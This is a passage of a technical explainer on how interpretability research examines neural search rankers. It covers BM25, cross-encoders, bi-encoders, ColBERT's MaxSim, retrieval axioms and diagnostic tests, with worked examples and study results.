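# How Neural Search Models Judge Relevance: Findings from Interpretability Research

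## What are neural rankers, and what would explain one?

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that deals with search. Its central task is ranking. When a user types a query, the search system gives each candidate document a relevance score and lists the results in order of score. A "document" may be a web page, an email or a single passage of text. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, call a text relevant when it is about the topic of the request and also serves the need behind it. Whether a text serves the need is harder to compute, because a page can repeat every word of a question without answering it.

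A neural ranker is a neural network that scores documents for a query. Engineers train it on many pairs of queries and documents instead of writing its scoring rule by hand, so the rule is spread over millions or billions of numerical weights. Commercial search engines have used such models for years. In October 2019, Google announced that it was applying BERT, a language model it had released a year earlier, to its search results. A month later, Microsoft said similar models had brought large improvements to Bing since that April.

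Most large systems search in two steps, which *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) calls "retrieve-then-rerank". A fast method scans the whole collection, which may hold billions of documents, and keeps hundreds or thousands of candidates. A slower and more accurate model, the reranker, then reorders them. The fast method is often a keyword formula, in which case the reranker scores only documents that share at least one word with the query (*Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT*, 2019).

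### BM25, a scoring rule that anyone can read

The standard keyword formula is BM25, and much of the research on neural rankers asks how far they resemble it. For a query q and a document d, the score is a sum over the words t that occur in both:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f · (k₁ + 1) / [ f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl) ]

Here f is the term frequency (TF), the number of times the word occurs in the document. |d| is the document's length and avgdl the average length in the collection. The constants k₁ and b are settings, usually between 1.2 and 2.0 for k₁ and between 0.5 and 0.8 for b. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that occur in few documents. If n of the N documents in the collection contain the word, then

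IDF(t) = ln[ (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) ]

In a collection of 10,000 documents, if 2,000 contain "diet" and 10 contain "heron", the IDF of "diet" is about 1.39 and the IDF of "heron" is about 6.86. For the query "heron diet", a match on "heron" therefore weighs almost five times as much as a match on "diet".

The fraction after the IDF makes each further occurrence of a word add less to the score, an effect called saturation. With k₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence counts as 1, two as 1.375 and three as 1.571, and the value never reaches 2.2. A document with three mentions of "diet" and none of "heron" therefore scores about 2.18, and would stay below 3.1 however often it repeated "diet", while a single mention of "heron" adds 6.86. The part of the formula containing b, called length normalisation, discounts matches in long documents, which tend to contain more of every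 word. At b = 0.75, one occurrence in a document of twice the average length counts as 0.71 instead of 1.

Anyone can break a BM25 score down into what each word contributed. But the formula ignores meaning, so a page about a "PC" gains nothing from the query "computer". Lin and colleagues describe BM25 as a family of related formulas, so a claim that a network behaves like BM25 always concerns one version of it. They cite two "BM25" rankings on one public leaderboard that scored 0.186 and 0.165 on the same measure, although studies have generally found such gaps statistically insignificant.

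Designers of early neural rankers built BM25-like parts into their models. K-NRM, from 2017, counted how many document words matched each query word at several levels of similarity, from exact to weak. This produces a soft term frequency, a count of matches that includes words of similar meaning, weighted by similarity. The transformer models that became dominant from 2019 have no such built-in parts. They may have learned an equivalent in training, but finding out requires examining their internal computations.

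### The parts of a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, about 30,500 rows in a typical BERT-based ranker. A token's row is its starting vector, which then passes through a stack of layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over the tokens of the text and adds a mixture of information from those with high weights to the token's vector. Researchers say the token "attends" to them. The MLP works on each token's vector separately, and its individual units are called neurons. Heads and MLPs both add their output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, so a result from an early layer can remain available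 to a late one. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, so 10.1 is head 1 of layer 10.

BERT-style models also use two tokens that don't stand for words. [SEP] marks the end of the query and the end of the document. [CLS] comes at the start, and in many rankers its vector after the last layer serves as the summary of the whole input. If the score depends only on that vector, everything in the query and document that affects the score must reach [CLS] through attention heads.

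### Four designs, and where each one computes relevance

A cross-encoder takes query and document together and outputs one relevance score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) writes the score as

s(q, d) = W · Enc([CLS], q, [SEP], d)₀ + b

where Enc(…)₀ is the final vector of [CLS], W a set of learned weights and b a learned constant, unrelated to the b of BM25. Query tokens and document tokens can exchange information in every layer, so the computation of relevance may lie anywhere in the network. The first BERT cross-encoder, monoBERT, came out of ordinary classification: its developers trained it to separate relevant from non-relevant candidates and then sorted documents by the output. Each pair of query and document needs its own full pass through the network, which is why cross-encoders serve as rerankers.

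A bi-encoder, also called a single-vector or dense retriever, processes the query and the document separately. It turns each into one vector and scores the pair with a simple comparison of the two, usually the dot product (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results). The model can compute document vectors long before any query arrives, which makes it practical to search a whole collection. It also means that each document's vector has to work for every possible query. Explaining a bi-encoder is largely a matter of explaining what its vectors contain.

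ColBERT introduced late interaction, in which the network encodes the query and document separately, keeps one vector per token, and only then compares the query's tokens with the document's. Clavié, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIR*, contrast this with single-vector search.

Large language models can rerank too. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) studies RankLLaMA, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that its developers trained further to score each document. The model has 32 layers with 32 heads each. In Llama models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. RankLLaMA's input puts the query first, so information can pass from query tokens to document tokens but not back, whereas in a BERT cross-encoder it can pass in both directions.

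Other systems prompt a language model, without extra training, to judge one document (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or sort a list (listwise). When the model outputs a sorted list, researchers have no single score per document to trace back to its origin. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) belongs to a line of work that scores documents by the attention weights between query and document tokens instead of using a generated answer.

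### Test collections and nDCG

Nearly all the studies draw on the same data. MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of web search queries and passages, is the usual training set and has very few relevance judgments per query. The TREC Deep Learning evaluations use the same passages but have far more judgments per query. Assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, graded results on a four-point scale for 43 passage queries in 2019 and 54 in 2020. BEIR gathers test sets from many fields, including nutrition, to measure how well models perform on material unlike their training data.

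The usual measure of ranking quality is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). It adds up the relevance grades of the results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the highest possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1. If a query has a single relevant document, nDCG is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.5 when it comes third.

### What an explanation is for

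In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) argue that the opacity of these models keeps researchers from diagnosing failures and from building smaller models that work as well, though they concede that users who get good results may not care how the ranker works. Rerankers also choose the passages that many AI systems use to write answers, so a bad ranking can harm an answer without the user noticing.

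*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) adds fairness and security to the reasons for explaining neural rankers. Models can learn prejudices about gender and ethnicity from click data. Small, deliberate changes to a text can disrupt its ranking. A model may also learn shortcuts that give correct results on test data for reasons no person would accept, and a quality measure such as nDCG cannot reveal this.

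Knowing the mechanism can also suggest a repair. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, inserted obscene and offensive words into harmless documents and collected 17,537 cases in which the insertion raised the relevance score. They had already found where their cross-encoder stores something like the IDF of each word, and they reduced the weight of the offensive words there. In about 80% of the cases, the altered document then ranked below the clean one. At one strong setting, nDCG was still 0.986. This was a first trial on one model with a fixed list of words, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who picks other words.

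### Post-hoc and mechanistic explanation

Researchers mean two different things by explaining a ranker. One is a post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a particular output after the fact, typically with a heat map over the words of the query and the document. Such a map may show that "chair" mattered for the top result of "can you do yoga from a chair", but not whether it mattered because the word is rare, because the page repeats it, or because it appears near the beginning.

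A mechanistic explanation aims to identify which components detect a match, where the result goes next, and how it becomes part of the score. The labels overlap somewhat, since Anand and colleagues apply "post-hoc" to any method that explains a model after training, which would include most mechanistic work. The practical difference is that a mechanism should hold for queries nobody has tried yet, while a heat map covers one ranking. Either kind of explanation can be wrong, and the usual check is fidelity, the degree to which predictions derived from the explanation match what the model does.

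### Kinds of evidence, from weaker to stronger

Evidence about a ranker's inner workings can be correlational or causal. If a researcher can predict a document's length from the vectors in layer 6, that evidence is correlational, because the prediction would work even if no later component used length. Causal evidence requires showing that the score changes when the researcher alters the length information inside the model.

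Behavioural tests reveal the least about a ranker's internal computation. Lu and colleagues take the text "Quebec is a small city in Canada." and append the word "Quebec". If the score rises for a query containing that word, the addition caused the rise. But the test doesn't show how the ranker computed the score, because many different computations, including BM25, would respond the same way.

To read information from a model's layer, researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier or regression trained on the model's internal vectors to test whether they contain, say, a word's frequency. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) classifies probing as a method that yields only correlations. Vast and colleagues add that very flexible probes give results that are hard to interpret, and that probes treat each vector as a whole and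 cannot single out neurons. They left probing out of their study for such reasons.

Attention weights are just as easy to inspect and overinterpret. Perlman and colleagues found that the first token in RankLLaMA receives a large share of the attention whatever the text is about, so they had to exclude it before they could interpret the remaining pattern.

Attribution divides a model's score among its inputs or internal units, often by calculating how sensitive the score is to each. Unlike a probe, it is calculated from the model's output, so a neuron with a large share is at least a good candidate for influencing the score. But attribution doesn't show what the neuron does. In their comparison of methods, Vast and colleagues name this as the main weakness of the attribution technique they rely on most, which ranks individual neurons by importance.

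Interventions provide the strongest evidence. In an ablation, researchers switch off a component, or replace its output with an average, and measure what is lost. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and measure how much the score changes. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents software that does this for search models, where researchers track the dot product in a bi-encoder and the output score in a cross-encoder. The copied value can be anything from a whole layer's residual stream to the output of a single attention head.

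Even interventions need careful interpretation, because a component may be sufficient for good ranking without being necessary if others can do the same work. To test for both, Perlman and colleagues applied RankLLaMA's trained attention weights to only one region of the network, then to every region except that one. Some regions helped a great deal on their own, yet leaving them out made little difference. These ablations give causal evidence about which layers matter. The researchers describe their account of how those layers relate to recognisable search signals, such as attention to rare words, as correlational, since it rests on the two appearing in the same places.

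The other difficulty is that patching takes many runs of the model for each component, so researchers tend to study small models and few of them. Lu and colleagues traced a full path from input to score in only one cross-encoder, and they leave open whether others work the same way. Vast and colleagues studied three cross-encoders on both familiar and unfamiliar data. They judged that patching would take too much computation, so they relied mainly on attribution, ablation and attention patterns.

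## Do neural rankers follow the rules of keyword search?

The keyword-search formula BM25 scores documents higher when they repeat query words, gives rare words more weight and penalizes long documents. Researchers have formalized properties like these as retrieval axioms, rules that a good ranking function should satisfy. Fang, Tao and Zhai published six in 2004, and by 2019 there were more than twenty. For a formula like BM25, a researcher can use algebra to check when an axiom holds. A neural ranker has too many weights for that, so researchers test it on real documents and count how often its rankings satisfy each axiom.

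### The axioms

Six axioms matter most for what follows. In each example the documents are alike in every respect except the one described.

- TFC1, a term frequency constraint: for the query "heron", a document with two mentions of "heron" should score higher than an equally long document with one.
- TFC2, which covers saturation: moving from one mention of "heron" to two should raise the score by more than moving from two to three.
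- TDC, a term discrimination constraint: for the query "heron diet", a document with two mentions of "heron" and one of "diet" should score at least as high as a document with one "heron" and two of "diet", because "heron" is the rarer word. Most tests use a corrected version called M-TDC.
- LNC1, a length normalisation constraint: if two documents differ only in that one has an extra word from outside the query, such as "Tuesday", the longer one should not score higher.
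- LNC2: a document pasted after itself several times should not score lower than the single copy.
- STMC1, a semantic matching constraint: for the query "heron", a document consisting of the word "egret" should score higher than one consisting of the word "carburettor".

### From an axiom to a pass rate

*An Axiomatic Approach to Diagnosing Neural IR Models* (Rennings, Moraes and Hauff, 2019) introduced diagnostic datasets for search. Each dataset contains every combination of a query and two documents from a collection that meets an axiom's conditions. The ranker scores both documents, and its pass rate is the share of pairs it puts in the order the axiom requires. Random guessing passes about half. The datasets can be very large because the axiom supplies the expected order, so nobody has to judge relevance.

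But real documents rarely meet the original conditions. In 50,477 six-sentence Wikipedia passages and 4,154 questions, the researchers found no case that met them for any of their four axioms. Even after they allowed longer queries and documents of roughly equal length, TFC1 had only six cases. They then required only that one document contain each query word at least as often as the other, and at least one query word more often, which produced about 3.5 million cases. For LNC2, they made artificial documents by repeating passages two to four times.

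BM25 passed 73% of the TFC1 cases, 98% of TFC2, all of M-TDC and 80% of LNC2, which tests repeated passages. Four neural rankers whose designs predate BERT passed 69% to 85% of the TFC1 cases, but only 56% to 60% of TFC2 and 48% to 76% of M-TDC. None passed more than 38% of LNC2, and none reached half even when Rennings and colleagues added repeated passages to the training data.

Models that followed the axioms more often were not reliably better at ranking. The neural model aNMM ranked best in the study, but query likelihood, an older keyword formula, passed more cases on every axiom. Across all six models, the correlation between ranking quality and average pass rate was 0.44, which is not statistically significant for so few models.

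BM25's 73% also needs explaining, since its formula always rewards an extra mention of a reasonably rare word when documents are the same length. Rennings and colleagues suggest the looser length condition may be responsible. If so, part of any ranker's failure rate may come from the dataset rather than the ranker.

### A better ranker that fails the tests

In *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, Câmara and Hauff (2022) applied the method to DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 66 million weights, which they trained as a cross-encoder to rerank web documents. The model read only the first 512 tokens of each document. It ranked documents much better than query likelihood did, with an nDCG of 0.363 against 0.263, but it did little better than chance on the nine axioms they tested.

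| Axiom | Query likelihood passes | DistilBERT passes | Axiom agrees with human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | 99% | 61% | 91% |
| TFC2 | 70% | 39% | 29% |
| M-TDC | 88% | 51% | 82% |
| LNC1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LNC2 | 100% | 0% | no data |
| STMC1 | 49% | 50% | 44% |

Only the LNC2 result is far below chance (the paper's text gives 6%, but its table gives zero). Câmara and Hauff point out that the ranker's behavior here is defensible, because repeating a document adds no new information. The STMC1 result surprised them more, since BERT is supposed to be good at matching by meaning. They measured similarity of meaning with an older kind of word vector, which is the same in every context, and they suspect that BERT represents similarity differently.

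Câmara and Hauff also divided the test queries into three groups by how many of the query's words appeared in the relevant document. DistilBERT ranked better than query likelihood in all three, including the group with the most shared words, which would be unlikely if it had learned nothing about word matching. They concluded that the existing axioms are unsuitable for analysing BERT and that researchers need different ones.

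### "All else equal"

A less drastic explanation is that an axiom compares documents that are the same in all other respects, and two real web pages never are. Suppose that for the query "heron diet" one page lists boats called "Heron" and sells diet drinks, while another of similar length explains what herons eat but uses the two words less often. This pair belongs in the loosened TFC1 dataset, and a good ranker will fail it by ranking the second page higher. A pass rate near 50% could therefore mean either that a ranker ignores term frequency or that it uses term frequency but other differences between the documents usually outweigh it.

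The last column of the table supports this reply for some axioms. It shows how often an axiom's order matched the order people's judgments gave, in cases that include a document people had judged relevant. For TFC2, LNC1 and STMC1 the match was 50% or less, so a ranker gains nothing by following them on such data. The reply is weaker for TFC1, which agreed with people 91% of the time but which DistilBERT followed only 61% of the time. However, the 91% comes from 1,416 of 119,690 cases, and the M-TDC figure from just 11. Câmara and Hauff don't report DistilBERT's pass rate on those cases separately.

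Breaking an axiom about document length does seem to accompany a practical fault. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) studied a collection of arguments on which neural models do worse than BM25. The neural models often returned very short, irrelevant texts, and all of the models violated LNC2. Removing short and noisy texts and adding missing relevance judgements raised their nDCG by as much as 0.52, but BM25 stayed ahead. The paper's explanation is that these models compress every document, long or short, into vectors of the same size. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) reports that BM25 obeys LNC1 almost perfectly, while TAS-B, a bi-encoder, frequently breaks it.

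Axioms can also be useful in training. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* cites work by Rosset and colleagues, who added axioms to the training objective and found that models learned faster and generalised better.

### ABNIRML: tests that hold more constant

MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *ABNIRML*, designed paired tests with tighter controls and used them to describe rankers, without assuming that any particular behaviour is correct. The tests are of three kinds:

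- Measure-and-match tests use natural documents that agree on one property, such as length, and differ on another, such as term frequency.
- Textual manipulation tests compare a document with an altered copy of itself, for instance one with its words shuffled.
- Dataset transfer tests borrow pairs that other researchers made for other purposes, such as sentences before and after a fluent speaker corrected them.

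For a query q, a ranker R and documents d₁ and d₂, a pair counts as +1 if R(q, d₁) − R(q, d₂) is greater than a threshold δ, as −1 if it is less than −δ, and as 0 otherwise. The test score is the average over all pairs. If a ranker scores d₁ clearly higher in 60% of pairs and d₂ clearly higher in 20%, the result is +0.40. Each model has its own δ, the median gap between neighbouring results in its top ten, so differences too small to change a ranking tend to count as 0. In the paraphrase test, neither document is expected to score higher, so the result is the share of pairs whose scores differ by more than δ.

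MacAvaney and colleagues compared eleven models, five of which are in the table: BM25, a BERT cross-encoder, the large version of a T5 reranker (which also reads query and document together), ColBERT, and the bi-encoder ANCE. A plus sign means documents with the property on the left scored higher. The first five rows use TREC 2019 passages.

| Property | BM25 | BERT | T5 | ColBERT | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
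| More query words, equal length | +1.00 | +0.54 | +0.53 | +0.53 | +0.47 |
| More relevant, equal term frequency | −0.03 | +0.34 | +0.53 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Words shuffled | 0.00 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.40 |
| Sentences shuffled | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Non-relevant sentence added | −0.03 | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.39 |
| Paraphrases scored differently (share) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
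| Corrected for fluency | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.24 | +0.17 |
| Correct answer, countries and cities | 0.00 | +0.09 | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Correct answer, people | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The top row shows a stronger effect of term frequency. The BERT cross-encoder here reached +0.54, whereas DistilBERT's 61% on TFC1 would be about +0.22 on this scale if one ignores the threshold. The two studies used different models and texts, and MacAvaney and colleagues used short passages and excluded very common words from their counts. Neural rankers evidently respond to repeated query words, though much less strictly than BM25. When term frequency is equal, BM25 has almost no other information to rank by, but the neural rankers can still separate more relevant passages from less relevant ones.

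Adding a non-relevant sentence is close to a clean test of LNC1, because the rest of the document stays the same. The neural rankers often scored the longer version higher, and other differences between documents can't explain that violation. A related test added likely search queries that another model had generated from the passage. BM25 scores tended to rise (+0.34), as expected, but scores from the BERT cross-encoder (−0.22) and T5 (−0.60) tended to fall. This may be partly because strings of search queries at the end of a passage make odd text.

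The BERT cross-encoder's scores for two paraphrases differed by more than δ in 82% of pairs, even though paraphrases are supposed to mean the same thing. This figure calls for some caution because the queries were random noun phrases found in both sentences, and a short phrase doesn't determine which of two similar sentences is more relevant. BM25 also gave the two sentences different scores in 60% of pairs, because paraphrases vary in length.

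For the factual test, the researchers took questions with known answers and replaced the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as one city with another. T5 and ColBERT scored the correct texts higher, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models use knowledge about the world. But a much simpler method, which only compares fixed word vectors, got +0.22 on countries and cities, the same as ColBERT, and +0.16 on people, slightly above T5. A right answer tends to appear near the words of its question in ordinary text, and that association may account for much of the effect.

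Some of these traits depend on the random seed used in training. MacAvaney and colleagues trained the BERT cross-encoder five times with different seeds. Results varied little on measure-and-match tests, with an average standard deviation of 0.035, but more on textual manipulation tests, where the average was 0.112. On one test, which removed punctuation and very common words, the five copies scored between −0.33 and +0.31. A finding about one trained copy of a model may therefore not hold for another.

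### Does a ranker need word order?

*The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?* (Rau and Kamps, 2022) found that a BERT cross-encoder ranked almost as well without normal word order if it was also trained without it. On the TREC 2020 queries, the model had an nDCG of 0.690 with unshuffled text. Shuffling the words of queries and passages only at test time lowered this to 0.518, not far above BM25 at 0.480. When the training texts were shuffled as well, the model reached 0.667. This appears to conflict with the earlier shuffling results, which suggest that BERT-style rankers succeed because they use word order.

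They then removed BERT's position embeddings, the part of the input that encodes where each token is in the sequence. The model could still distinguish query tokens from passage tokens but had no information about their order. It scored 0.663, a drop that was not statistically significant. On a collection of news articles that none of the models had trained on, the version without position embeddings scored slightly higher than the original, 0.462 against 0.443.

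The two studies are consistent. *ABNIRML* shows that rankers trained on ordinary text react when it is scrambled, and Rau and Kamps found the same in their test-time condition. Rau and Kamps also tested whether a ranker needs word order to perform well, and on these collections it mostly does not. MacAvaney and colleagues found that a BERT-style model trained to compare sentences, but not to rank, barely reacted to shuffling (−0.06). Models thus seem to learn to depend on word order when they are trained to rank normal text, whether or not it helps them much.

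Rau and Kamps attribute BERT's lead over BM25 to the exchange of information between query and passage tokens, and to word vectors that reflect the surrounding words regardless of their order. Their experiments make grammar an unlikely explanation but do not test these alternatives directly. Average scores can also hide failures on queries where word order is essential. A model without position information cannot distinguish "flights from Paris to London" from "flights from London to Paris", but this will barely affect its average score if the test set has few such queries.

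### Where BERT and BM25 disagree

A companion study, *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (Rau and Kamps, 2022), compared a cross-encoder's ranking with the BM25 ranking it started from. Only 33% of the cross-encoder's top ten had been in BM25's top ten. Another 41% came from ranks 11 to 100, 19% from ranks 101 to 500 and 6% from below that. The two agreed more in the other direction, since documents that BM25 ranked high seldom ended up near the bottom of the cross-encoder's ranking.

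BM25 could not have made most of the cross-encoder's promotions of good documents. Of the highly relevant documents in the cross-encoder's top ten, 60% had been outside BM25's top ten. But three quarters of the non-relevant documents in its top ten also came from lower in BM25's ranking, and it ranked some highly relevant documents from BM25's top ten below tenth place.

Rau and Kamps replaced parts of the passages with a placeholder token to separate exact matching from the other signals the model uses. With only the query words visible, the cross-encoder's nDCG fell from 0.693 to 0.317, well below BM25's 0.496. With only the query words hidden, it was 0.499, about the same as BM25.

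Rau and Kamps infer that the cross-encoder makes too little use of exact matches. The hidden-words result is strong evidence that it can rank by context. The 0.317 score is harder to interpret, because passages made up mostly of placeholders are unlike the data used to train it to rank, and that mismatch may account for some of the drop.

### Words that are rare in training

Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *Match Your Words! A Study of Lexical Matching in Neural Information Retrieval*, measured exact matching without altering any text. They ask how strongly a query word marks out the relevant documents, and then how strongly it marks out the documents that a model actually retrieves. For both they use the Robertson–Spärck Jones weight:

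RSJ(t) = log[ p(t | R) · p(¬t | ¬R) / ( p(¬t | R) · p(t | ¬R) ) ]

Here p(t | R) is the share of relevant documents that contain the word t, p(t | ¬R) is the share among all other documents, and ¬t means that the word is absent. The model's weight uses its top 100 results in place of the relevant documents. The difference, the model's weight minus the user's, is positive if the model returns too many documents with the word and negative if it returns too few.

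Suppose that 80% of the relevant documents and 1% of the others contain "heron". With natural logarithms, the user's weight for the word is log 396, or about 5.98. If only half of a model's top 100 documents contain the word, as do 1% of the rest, the model's weight is log 99, or about 4.60. The difference, −1.39, means the model undervalues the word.

On familiar web queries, the average differences were small: −0.26 for a standard bi-encoder, −0.07 for the bi-encoder TAS-B and +0.03 for ColBERT. The gaps were larger for some important words. In the query "does legionella pneumophila cause pneumonia", the user's weight for "legionella" is 14.85. BM25 gave it 15.08, ColBERT 13.65 and the standard bi-encoder only 10.63. A section below covers how ColBERT handles exact matches.

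Formal and colleagues then looked at words that occur in fewer than 10 of the more than 500,000 training queries. Every neural model matched these words less well than equally important words it had seen more often. Most of the models also ranked results less well on queries containing a rare word than on queries with important but familiar words. The standard bi-encoder's nDCG was 0.27 lower and ColBERT's was 0.38 lower, while TAS-B's was about the same. BM25's was 0.10 higher. There were only 42 rare words and 37 queries containing one, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

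On a biomedical and a financial collection, neural models undervalued words that are much more common there than in the web collection they were trained on. This suggests that a model learns how much each word matters in its training collection and keeps using those weights where they no longer fit. BM25 avoids this problem because it recalculates IDF for each collection it searches, but it overvalued query words in both collections, by 0.83 on average, compared with 0.18 for ColBERT.

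The method counts words in the results without examining the models' internals, so it cannot show whether a model retrieved a document because of a particular word or because of something that tends to occur with that word.

### Giving the cross-encoder a BM25 score

If a cross-encoder already computed everything that BM25 computes, giving it the BM25 score would not help. Askari, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* by training four cross-encoders with and without the score. They converted the score to a whole number, so that a BM25 score of 11 becomes "22", and wrote it between the query and the passage.

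All four models improved on every measure. A standard-size BERT's nDCG rose from 0.399 to 0.422 on MS MARCO and from 0.689 to 0.705 on TREC 2020. Combining the BM25 and BERT scores afterward instead lowered nDCG, to 0.270 with a plain sum and 0.353 with a tuned weighted sum. The cross-encoder evidently learned when to rely on the BM25 score, which a fixed combination cannot do.

For the query "what is the shingles jab?", for example, the ordinary cross-encoder ranked a passage about wooden roof shingles first and the passage about the vaccine 104th. The version with the BM25 score in its input ranked the vaccine passage first and the roofing passage 69th.

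Askari and colleagues also repeated the test in which only query words stay visible. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage. On questions with a numerical answer, BM25 scored 0.200, the ordinary cross-encoder 0.177 and the cross-encoder with the injected score 0.215. On questions asking for a description, the ordinary cross-encoder scored 0.224, slightly ahead of BM25 at 0.215, and the injected score raised it to 0.245. The weakness in exact matching that Rau and Kamps reported is therefore much smaller here and depends on the type of question.

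The gains show that the BM25 score contained information the cross-encoder was not using, but they don't show what that information was. It could plausibly be word rarity. A cross-encoder processes one query and one passage at a time, so it relies on what it learned in training to estimate how common each word is, while the BM25 score takes into account how many passages in the whole collection contain the word. This explanation would fit the trouble neural models have with unfamiliar words.

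BM25 scores also help large language models rank documents. In *InsertRank* (2025), adding the scores to the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's rankings on two test collections, one of them medical. Rescaling the scores changed the results by less than 1%.

### Newer rerankers

Tests on recent language models suggest the same mixture of independence from BM25 and sensitivity to shared words. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) examined whether rerankers built on large language models are in effect BM25 with a better grasp of vocabulary. Every reranker received the same small groups of closely related news articles, which people had already gathered by topic. The three language models ranked the articles differently from keyword methods, and they also differed from one another in how much the articles they chose repeated the same content.

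Shared words can cause a neural ranker to make errors in particular cases, even when its rankings differ from BM25's overall. *Language Model Re-rankers are Fooled by Lexical Similarities* (2025), a study that included GPT-4o, argues that current rerankers make such errors. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) compared 22 reranking methods and found that those based on large language models did very well on familiar queries but inconsistently on new ones. It measured only ranking quality, so poor word matching is one of several possible causes of the inconsistency.

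## How does ColBERT match the words of a query to a document?

ColBERT's score is a sum with one term for each query token, so anyone can see how much each token added. Each token of the query and the document has its own vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. ColBERT compares these vectors with a formula called MaxSim:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ( qᵢ · dⱼ )

Here qᵢ is the vector of the i-th query token and dⱼ is the vector of the j-th document token. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. MaxSim takes each query token's highest similarity to any document token and adds up these maxima.

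The table works this through with invented similarities for the query "what herons eat" and the document "herons hunt small fish".

| Query token | herons | hunt | small | fish | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| herons | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| eat | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The score is 0.45 + 0.94 + 0.66 = 2.05, and "herons" contributes 46% of it. If every similarity were either 1 or 0, MaxSim would count the query words that occur in the document. Unlike BM25, MaxSim doesn't use term frequency, so a second "herons" in the document would raise the score only if its vector had a similarity above 0.94.

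The table does not show why "eat" is closer to "hunt" than to "fish". The vectors come from a full BERT network, so the vector labelled "hunt" also includes information from the words around it. *A model and package for German ColBERT* (2025) gives an example of this with the query "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?" ("What is the capital of France?"). The query token "Hauptstadt" has a similarity of 0.964 to "Hauptstadt" in a document and 0.909 to the word before it, "die" ("the").

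*Diagnosable ColBERT* (Remy, 2026), a position paper on medical search, calls the interpretability of token scores shallow for a related reason. The scores explain the match between one query and one document, but they don't show whether the model has learned a medical concept well enough to recognise it in other wordings.

### The white-box study

In *A White Box Analysis of ColBERT*, Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2020) looked beyond single pairs for regularities across many queries. They used all 400 queries from the TREC 2019 and 2020 evaluations and had ColBERT rerank up to 1,000 BM25 candidates for each. Most of these queries have no relevance judgements, but the analysis needs only the model's scores.

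They simplified the model by leaving out the [Q] and [D] markers, which tell the network whether it is reading a query or a document, and the padding tokens that ColBERT normally adds to queries. The simplified model ranked almost as well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.343 on MS MARCO, against 0.349 for the published model. They also examined a BERT that had not been trained to rank, to find out what ColBERT learns from training on relevance.

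The researchers first tested whether ColBERT treats rare words as more important, as BM25 does through IDF. They removed one query word's contribution from each document's score, ranked the documents again and compared the two rankings using τ_AP. This measure gives more weight to agreement at the top of the list and equals 1 when the rankings are identical, so a low value means that the word mattered. Across words, τ_AP correlated with IDF at −0.4. Removing a rare word therefore tends to change the ranking more, but a linear relationship with IDF accounts for only about 16% of the variation in τ_AP.

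Above an IDF of 8, the relationship was even looser. Formal and colleagues suggest that ColBERT may have learned that some rare words are unimportant. Another possible reason is that nearly all the BM25 candidates contain the rare word, so removing it lowers every score by a similar amount. A third is that another query word may carry the same information.

One example is the query "the symptoms of shingles". Removing "shingles" from the sum gave a τ_AP of 0.88, not much lower than the 0.93 for removing "of". In the documents, "of" mostly matched the word "shingles", which suggests that the vector for "of" had taken on part of the meaning of "shingles". Removing "shingles" leaves this partial copy in place, so the test probably underestimates how much some words matter.

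The second question was which words have to match exactly. For each query token t, the researchers separated the documents in which its best match was the same token from those in which it was a different one:

Δ(t) = (average similarity when the best match is t) − (average similarity when it is another token)

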